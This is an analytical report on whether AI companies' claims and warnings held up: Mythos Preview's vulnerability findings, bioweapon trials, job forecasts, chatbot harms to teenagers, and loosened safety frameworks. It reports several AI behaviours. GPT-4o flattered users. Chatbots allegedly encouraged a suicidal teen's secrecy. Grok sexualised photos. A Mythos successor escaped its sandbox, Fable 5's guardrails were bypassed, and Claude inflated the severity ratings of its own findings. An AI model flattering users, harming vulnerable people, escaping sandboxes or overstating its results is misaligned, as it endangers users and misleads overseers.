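These networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

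In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and wrote that the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models is "just not true". The institute's results do not refute him directly, because attacking a network is a different task from searching source code for mistakes. But Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. This was not a controlled comparison, since the code differed and the effort may have too, but a gap that large is hard to reconcile with Schneier's claim.

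Sceptics relied heavily on a study by AISLE, a security company with its own AI tools. Its researchers used much cheaper models to rediscover a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had publicised. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that they did not claim to have rediscovered a second flaw, in OpenBSD. They also tested only whether the models could reason about exploiting a flaw, and accepted that actually exploiting one might require a model like Mythos. This evidence does not justify Newport's suggestion, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few tests.

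### How many of the flaws were real?

Anthropic's update in May answered part of Khlaaf's objection. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% valid and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 ratings would be confirmed.

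Anthropic has since kept a public tally. The table's May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the later figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Valid, as a share of those assessed | 90.6% | 94.2% |
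| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The November column covers flaws of every severity found by all of Anthropic's models, while the May assessments cover only flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. In both months, a supporter could say that more than 90% of the findings people had assessed were real, and a critic could say that fewer than 2% of all the findings the models had reported had a patch.

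Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had patches. Few had them partly because assessing a flaw takes expert time, many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. In May, the company could also say that most reports were recent. That explanation is weaker six months later, when only 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch, although new reports keep arriving. Some reports may also be false alarms, because 3,225 of the 5,087 went straight to maintainers without an independent check.

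About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, went through Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 202 fixed flaws, 0.8% of the 26,153 findings Anthropic then claimed, and 245 findings that the company had withdrawn. He asked how more than 90% of the findings could be valid if Anthropic had withdrawn more than maintainers had fixed.

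The definitions explain some of this conflict. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry also counts as withdrawn if the flaw was already known or if editing its description created a new entry, so a withdrawal does not always mean the model made a mistake. But the records did contain errors. Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws when its ledger showed 202, a difference Garrity could not explain. In November the company lowered three of its totals, mainly because it had counted many flaws twice.

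Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The outside firms had also downgraded many of the flaws they assessed in May. The figure of 6,202 serious flaws was Claude's own estimate, and it was too high.

### What happened at curl

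Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. He was promised access to Mythos Preview but never got it. In May, someone else used the model to scan curl's code for him, and the resulting report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that his team accepted one as a low-severity flaw. Three were false alarms about behaviour curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

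One in five is far below 90.6%, and bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If each finding had a 90.6% chance of being valid, the chance that at most one of the five would be valid is less than one in 2,000. But curl is an unusual project. In the previous eight to ten months, its developers had already fixed between two and three hundred bugs found with the help of other AI tools, so few easy ones remained.

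Curl's developers also define a valid finding more strictly than Anthropic does. In its statistics, Anthropic counts a finding as valid if an outside firm considers it real, even if the maintainer has good reasons not to fix it. The effect was clear in November, when a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed security flaws. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 more as ordinary bugs. By their count, 91% of the reports identified a real problem in the code and 11% identified a security flaw. The maintainers had raised their threshold for security flaws since the spring, which lowered the second figure.

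A single scan is also weak evidence of what a model can find. The curl release that followed in June fixed 18 flaws, none above medium severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. People found them in a community effort after the Mythos scan, so the scan had missed most of them. In October curl fixed its first high-severity flaw in three years, which an Anthropic researcher had found with the company's scanning service.

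Stenberg's criticism was narrower than the word "marketing" suggests. He doubted that Mythos was much better than its rivals, but he also wrote that AI tools in general find flaws "significantly better" than any older kind of software. In 2026 curl was receiving four to five times as many security reports as in 2024, and their quality had risen.

### Where the Mythos claim stands in December 2026

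The disclosure has proved largely accurate. Thousands of the flaws were real, and hundreds have patches that anyone can inspect. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before it reveals the details, so outsiders can later check that the company has not changed its account. The statement about "every major" operating system and browser is harder to confirm, because the public records cover open-source projects and much of Windows and macOS is not open source.

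Mythos Preview was exceptional only briefly. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that AI models' cybersecurity abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra guardrails. According to Techdirt, the US government imposed export controls about a week later, after someone got round the guardrails, and Anthropic shut the model down. It returned on 1 July. In November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a stronger successor to Mythos.

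Models that anyone can download are a better test of the warning, because their users can remove the safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that such models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. That gap would put them at roughly the level of Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it.

Some governments share Anthropic's concern. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reported that, according to a US official, Mythos had found flaws in classified systems during an authorised test. The same month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). These agencies do not sell AI models, although they may have relied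 partly on what the companies told them.

There is less evidence that the predicted wave of attacks has occurred. In Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) notes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and no catastrophe followed. As late as October, Hassabis said current systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage.

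80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* argues that the absence of visible disasters is only weak evidence of exaggeration. Guardrails may have worked, criminals may have been slow to change their habits, and victims may not have noticed the break-ins. These explanations are reasonable for the first few months, but they will become less convincing if downloadable models of this strength circulate for a year or two and serious attacks do not increase. Anthropic's warning was about models without safeguards, which are only now becoming available.

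### Biological weapons

In 2023, Amodei warned the Senate that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by July 2026 if nobody put guardrails in place. That deadline has passed with no publicly known attack of this kind. This is weak evidence about whether he was right, because he was forecasting what AI would be able to do, and companies have since added guardrails.

Trials with volunteers provide more direct evidence. In a study published in January 2024, OpenAI gave 50 biologists and 50 students research tasks. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better than those who had only the internet, but the difference could have been chance. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people drew up written plans. Those with internet access alone scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that a model gave dangerous help,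 and introduced stricter safeguards.

A good plan does not guarantee success in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory work related to the skills an attacker would need. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but again the difference could have been chance.

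On this evidence, Amodei was right that models would become much more useful for planning, but by mid-2025 they had not given beginners the practical skill his forecast required. Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's prospectus describes its best ones as a meaningful help, but here the company is judging its own forecast.

### Entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The five years end in May 2030, so the forecast could still come true.

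American unemployment stayed between 4% and 5% for the rest of 2025. The clearest sign that AI was affecting employment was among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. They found that employment in this group had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to that of other workers. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the drop, though the researchers tried to account for shocks to individual companies.

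In March 2026 Anthropic's own economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, and only tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people for those jobs. A company that wanted to exaggerate its product's power would have had little reason to publish this. The evidence so far suggests that Amodei was right about which workers would be affected, but that the effect is much smaller than he predicted.

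### Swarms of agents

Amodei's warning about swarms of agents taking over the internet cannot be proved wrong before September 2027. Even then, people may dispute the result because nobody has defined what taking over the internet would mean. Outsiders could check a version of the warning that predicted, for example, that a security firm would find a botnet run by AI agents without human direction and larger than Mirai, which controlled about 600,000 devices in 2016.

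The break-ins of summer 2026 make part of the forecast more plausible, but they do not show that agents could keep control of hundreds of thousands of machines while defenders tried to remove them. If companies slow down as Amodei asked, he could still have been right even if no such attack happens in 2027.

### Predicting capability and predicting harm

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

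This is a good reason to take company leaders seriously when they predict what the next models will be able to do. They see results from unreleased models and decide how much to spend on training new ones. But mathematics scores, like the revenue figures Todd also examined, do not measure harm.

The harm an AI model causes depends on who gets hold of it and how well defences work, as well as on what it can do. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack, a 30% chance that someone who wants to carry it out gets hold of the model, and a 20% chance that the defences then fail. The chance of a successful attack is about 5%. A forecaster who put the first figure at 50% would get 3%. Most of the uncertainty is about attackers and defenders, and AI companies have no special knowledge of either.

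A forecasting tournament held in 2022 supports this distinction. Superforecasters thought there was a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters also put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, against the experts' 3%. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions in 2025, it found that the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others, so the superforecasters' low Olympiad forecast gives little reason to discount their optimism about extinction.

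## Does the social media record carry over to AI companies?

An AI company's forecast about future systems may take years to check, but anyone can compare its statements about the chatbots it already sells with what happened to their users. Several companies now have a record with consumer products, and some critics think it repeats the history of social media.

### The argument that it does

Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch compare AI companions to social media in their introduction to McLean's *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We’re Giving It Our Hearts*, an essay on chatbots that act as a friend or partner. They write that many of the companies behind social media are building chatbots for children, and that the promise to ease loneliness is familiar. They believe that business models based on how long and how often people use a product have already led to widespread addiction.

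Only some AI companies have a social media record of their own. Meta, Google, Snap and Elon Musk's businesses have offered both social platforms and chatbots. OpenAI and Character.AI, the companies in the best-known lawsuits over chatbot users' deaths, never ran a large social network, although Character.AI's founders came from Google.

The point about engagement is stronger. McLean, a former teacher who builds AI tools for classrooms, reports that Character.AI users spent an average of over two hours on the platform once they had sent a first message. Many companion apps are free but sell subscriptions that remove delays and message limits, which bother people more as they become attached.

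Gaia Bernstein, a law professor, thinks AI companies are guiltier than social media companies. In *Why AI Companies Are Morally More Guilty Than Social Media?*, she argues that Facebook was careless at first and became reckless only when it learned of the harm and carried on. She argues that AI developers were reckless from the start, because they had long worried that human-like chatbots could make people emotionally dependent. She adds that Character.AI and others promised safeguards after a boy's death, and that another family then sued over ChatGPT.

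In that last step, Bernstein uses a promise by Character.AI to argue that OpenAI broke its word, but OpenAI didn't make that promise. She also treats the families' allegations as established. Her argument about knowledge doesn't depend on either point.

### The argument that it does not

Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children* that comparing AI with social media "probably distorts more than it sharpens". Most people on social media consume what a few others have made, and an algorithm chooses it for them. A chatbot does nothing until the user types something, so he expects people to use it more creatively.

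This description fits a teenager writing an essay with ChatGPT better than one using Character.AI. McLean's use of Character.AI was closer to scrolling than to writing. When she opened an account, the app recommended characters to her, and she typed little more than "OK" and "What happens next?" while the first character turned the story sexual and coercive. Chatbots are also becoming less passive. In autumn 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents, in ChatGPT.

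Another difference, which Dean Ball does not rely on, is how the companies make money. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount whether she chats for ten minutes a day or three hours, and longer chats use more computing power. A social network funded by advertising earns more from every extra minute. But most people use ChatGPT without paying, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in early 2026. Companies that sell subscriptions can also profit from users' attachment to a chatbot, as when the boy in the Character.AI case spent his snack money on a subscription.

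AI companies also admitted earlier than social media companies did that their technology carried risks. Bernstein counts this against them because it shows they knew about the risks. The admission is also some evidence of honesty, but only about the risks they named. For example, a parent who had heard that AI might one day threaten humanity would not have learned from that warning what a chatbot might say to a lonely 14-year-old.

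### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 Sam Altman announced an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and said it had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". OpenAI had already published rules instructing its models not to be sycophantic, that is, not to flatter users or agree with them just to please them.

Within days users were posting examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published explanations on 29 April and 2 May. The second described how the mistake had happened:

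1. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this pushed the model towards agreement.
2. The update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it.
3. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.
4. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its checks before release, and it trusted the good results over the testers.

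OpenAI acknowledged that a flattering model could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health. The error resembles that of social media companies, because OpenAI had trained its product on what users liked in the moment. But Meta never published its Project Mercury result, whereas OpenAI explained within a week how it had overruled its own testers. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about the flattery, which any user could see, but nobody outside the company could have known about the testers.

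### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before that update. He had first used ChatGPT for homework. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August. According to their complaint, ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information about methods, and suggested how to present his questions so that it would answer them. They also said that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

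On the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, more than four months after his death, the company wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The disclosure was important because the people most attached to a chatbot are likely to have the longest conversations.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken the terms of use by bypassing its safeguards, and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using ChatGPT. His history is relevant to causation, as Kaley's was in the Los Angeles trial over Instagram and YouTube. The argument about terms of use is weaker, since a safeguard for suicidal teenagers has to work even when they try to bypass it.

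Chat records distinguish these cases from those against Meta, where courts had to infer much of the harm from surveys and design documents. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, Charbel Habib describes a painting by his 15-year-old son Mathias, who had written on the back that "the flourishing mind suffers". Habib says ChatGPT and his son used the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, 32 times in three sessions. Such records can show what a chatbot said and sometimes that a child took up its language, but not whether the child would have lived without the chatbot.

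### How many users are at risk?

On 14 October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax many of ChatGPT's restrictions for adults. Thirteen days later the company published estimates that, in a typical week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that meant roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

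In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so a service with as many users as ChatGPT would reach many people at risk even if it affected none of them. The 1.2 million figure therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT made those people suicidal, but it does show how much depends on the chatbot's answers. If only 1% of them got a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

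OpenAI also said that its newest model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company wrote the tests and defined the right answers with clinicians it had recruited, so outsiders could not fully check the improvement. The prevalence figures are more credible because they were likely to hurt OpenAI. It published them while the Raines were suing it, and any later plaintiff could quote them.

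### OpenAI's legal position

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and in August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards. Dean Ball sees the first of these steps as proof that lawsuits already work as regulation. The steps equally support the critics' complaint that companies release a product first and make it safe later.

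Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it made unfounded claims of safety, including its app's age rating and a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also say it used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to keep people engaged. Seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), whereas attorneys general from both parties sued Meta.

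OpenAI replied that its protections for young users lead the industry and that no system can be perfect. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Both figures may be accurate and still leave out the children the lawsuits are about, a weakness they share with Meta's "prevalence" figures. If 95% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5% spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes. A teenager who does homework with ChatGPT may also confide in it at night, as Adam Raine did.

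In another case, over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This does not contradict the company's public warnings about misuse, because it can expect some users to be violent without knowing which ones.

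California has grouped many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. KQED reported on 1 December 2026 that the families there were still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. The states' claims of deception remain allegations, unlike those that juries have upheld against Meta.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, including some presented as therapists and doctors. Its app was once rated for ages 12 and over. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, had believed the app was just a game. She sued that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexual and emotionally dependent relationship.

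The company announced new protections for minors the same day. McLean tested them informally in the summer of 2025. Posing as an 18-year-old, she tried four of the characters the app suggested, all of them sexually aggressive or cruel. She then opened an account as a 13-year-old and could still talk to three of them. One person's test cannot show how often safeguards fail, but these characters were the first ones the app suggested.

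In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed, and was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November, more than a year after the lawsuit was filed. In January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury decided what had caused the deaths or whether Character.AI had misled parents.

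Kentucky sued Character.AI a day after news of the settlements. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its platform and users' conversations up for sale. Oregon objected, and its Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that the conversations came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

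Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction with an offer of more than $32 million. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the bidder's owner was secret until a judge made Character.AI name the investment firm behind it. Character.AI promised that no accounts of under-18 users would go to the buyer (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), but it can keep that promise only for users it knows to be minors. The attorneys general had told the court that weak age checks had probably led the company to class many children as adults, according to a summary of their notice in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

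The limit on minors' chats is also voluntary, and a buyer could reverse it, an objection raised in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal guidelines for staff and contractors on what its chatbots could say, a document of more than 200 pages. One rule allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

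Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. That defence is hard to accept, since the document was the policy and several departments had approved it. The rules described what Meta would tolerate, but they do not show how often its chatbots behaved that way with children.

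Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, and in January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. The same month, filings in New Mexico's child safety case quoted internal messages suggesting that Mark Zuckerberg had resisted tighter limits on companions for minors. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. The 2026 verdicts against Meta concerned its social networks, so they do not settle whether it misled anyone about its chatbots.

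This case best supports Haidt and Rausch. The company is the same, the information again came from a leak, and the correction followed the publicity.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Grok's terms banned sexual images of children and pornographic depictions of real people. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok would edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in revealing clothes, and would post the results publicly.

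The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could easily be a fifth higher or lower.

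When journalists asked for comment, xAI sent the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies." Musk said in mid-January that he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok, "literally zero". The researchers had counted sexualised images, including those of people in underwear or swimwear, so his denial could be accurate without answering the complaint. xAI first limited image editing on X to paying users and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations that month, and some of the people depicted sued.

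The pictures were public, so no company hid this harm. But xAI had misstated its own safeguard, because its product made the images for anyone who asked even though its rules forbade them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell parents. Four of the orders went to social media companies or their owners (Alphabet, Instagram, Meta and Snap), and a fifth went to xAI, which by then owned X. The other two went to Character.AI and OpenAI, and Anthropic did not receive one.

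The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in 2029.

A newer investigation could lead to a lawsuit sooner. On 14 October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The agency is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, so it may compare what each company advertised with what it knew.

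### Do chatbots help some users?

In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72% of American teenagers said they had used a companion chatbot, and nearly a third found talking to an AI at least as satisfying as talking to a person.

In a study of 1,006 adult students who used the companion app Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. McLean cites the study as a warning because 8% of the students said Replika had displaced their relationships with people, as did 13% of those in crisis. But the students in crisis were those same 30, so the 13% is four people, and about 11 of the 30 said Replika had improved their relationships with others. All of these answers are opinions about a product's effects, like the teenagers' answers in Instagram's surveys, and people whom Replika had harmed may have stopped using it before the study.

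Experiments suggest that a chatbot's design matters. Researchers at Dartmouth College built one specifically for therapy and tested it on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% over four weeks, a larger improvement than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, a safeguard that teenagers using commercial apps usually don't have.

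The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 adults. Those who used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use. OpenAI helped publish this unflattering result in March 2025, before any of the lawsuits over ChatGPT described here. Facebook kept its comparable research private until Haugen leaked it.

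### Do the companies stress catastrophe and play down everyday harm?

How the facts reached the public gives one measure of each company's openness.

| Problem | Who revealed it | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users, April 2025 | Explained its mistake within a week |
| Weaker safeguards in long ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI, August 2025 | Disclosed it the day the Raines sued |
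| ChatGPT users showing signs of suicidal planning | OpenAI, October 2025 | Published its own estimate |
| Character.AI's relationship with a 14-year-old | His mother's lawsuit, October 2024 | Announced safeguards the same day |
| Meta's rules on "sensual" chats with children | Reuters, from a leak, August 2025 | Confirmed the document and cut the passages |
| Grok's sexualised images | Users and researchers, January 2026 | Dismissed press questions, then added limits |

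The charge that AI companies talk about extinction while playing down everyday harm fits xAI best. Musk has warned of AI catastrophe for more than a decade, yet his company brushed off questions about pictures its product was making that week. The charge does not fit Character.AI, which was never prominent among the companies warning of catastrophe, or Meta, whose chief executive, Zuckerberg, plays down such warnings. Both still gave parents too little information about their chatbots, so a company can keep quiet about everyday harm without talking about extinction.

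OpenAI's record is mixed. Altman has spoken about everyday harm more openly than a cautious lawyer would advise. In a September 2025 interview, he reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and about a tenth of all people use ChatGPT, so about 1,500 of those who died each week had probably talked to it. He said "we probably didn't save their lives". This was a rough estimate, but an executive trying to hide the subject would not have offered it. He has also warned that people use ChatGPT as a therapist without the legal confidentiality a therapist provides.

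OpenAI's tests in early 2025 support the charge better than its statements do, because the company had prepared more carefully for rare disasters than for the harm an agreeable chatbot might do to an unhappy user. It checked whether new models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it had no release test for flattery, which anyone using ChatGPT could encounter. Ten days before the GPT-4o update, it had also dropped persuasion from the list of severe dangers it tracks for each model. It did not say until October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

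Anthropic, which issues some of the starkest warnings, faces no comparable case. It requires users to be adults, and it found in a June 2025 study of its own data that companionship and role-play made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude. It has therefore had less everyday harm of this kind to disclose, and its candour about products for children is largely untested.

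## Do AI companies act as if they believed their warnings?

The AI companies that warn of catastrophe have had several years to act on their warnings. By Spence's reasoning about costly signals, an action is evidence that a company believes its warnings only if a company that didn't believe them would be less likely to take it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company believes its warnings. If 95% of companies that believe their warnings would sign a safety pledge, and 90% of those that don't would sign too, a signature raises the listener's estimate only to 51%. If 60% of the believers would hold back a profitable model, but only 20% of the others would, holding back a model raises the estimate from 50% to 75%.

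### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Their promises included having people attack their models to find weaknesses, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The companies gained good publicity and gave up little, since breaking a promise carried no penalty and the government set up no system to monitor compliance.

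In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked what the 16 companies had done to meet their commitments by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the item described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

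The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with four points (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they did by giving a federal institute access to their models.

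Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven scored zero. Secrecy may partly explain this, because thieves could also read a public description of a company's defences. The second-lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is a poor explanation for that result, because a reward works only if people know about it.

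The scores can also overstate how much companies did. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they had no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of the commitments or would have done the same without them.

### How safety frameworks work, and how companies loosened them

A safety framework can cost a company more than a general pledge, because it may delay a product. It has three parts, which Anthropic's rules on weapons illustrate:

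1. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
2. A test shows whether a model has reached the threshold.
3. If it has, or if the company can't rule it out, the framework requires a safeguard, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It activated the policy's stricter weapons-related safeguards in May 2025, so the policy did affect what the company did. Anthropic has also admitted small lapses, disclosing in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Disclosing such a trivial delay was candid, but the company responded by loosening the rule, extending the interval between tests from three months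 to six to avoid rushed work.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and all three companies have revised theirs since.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Said its use of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Dropped a promise to design the tests for each danger level before building models at the level below |
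| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security must stop |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry |
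| July 2026 | Anthropic | Specified that AI-assisted research does not cross its threshold while overall progress is steady or slowing |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause about rivals. Before making an adjustment, it would confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that overall danger would not rise meaningfully, though it would make these judgements itself.

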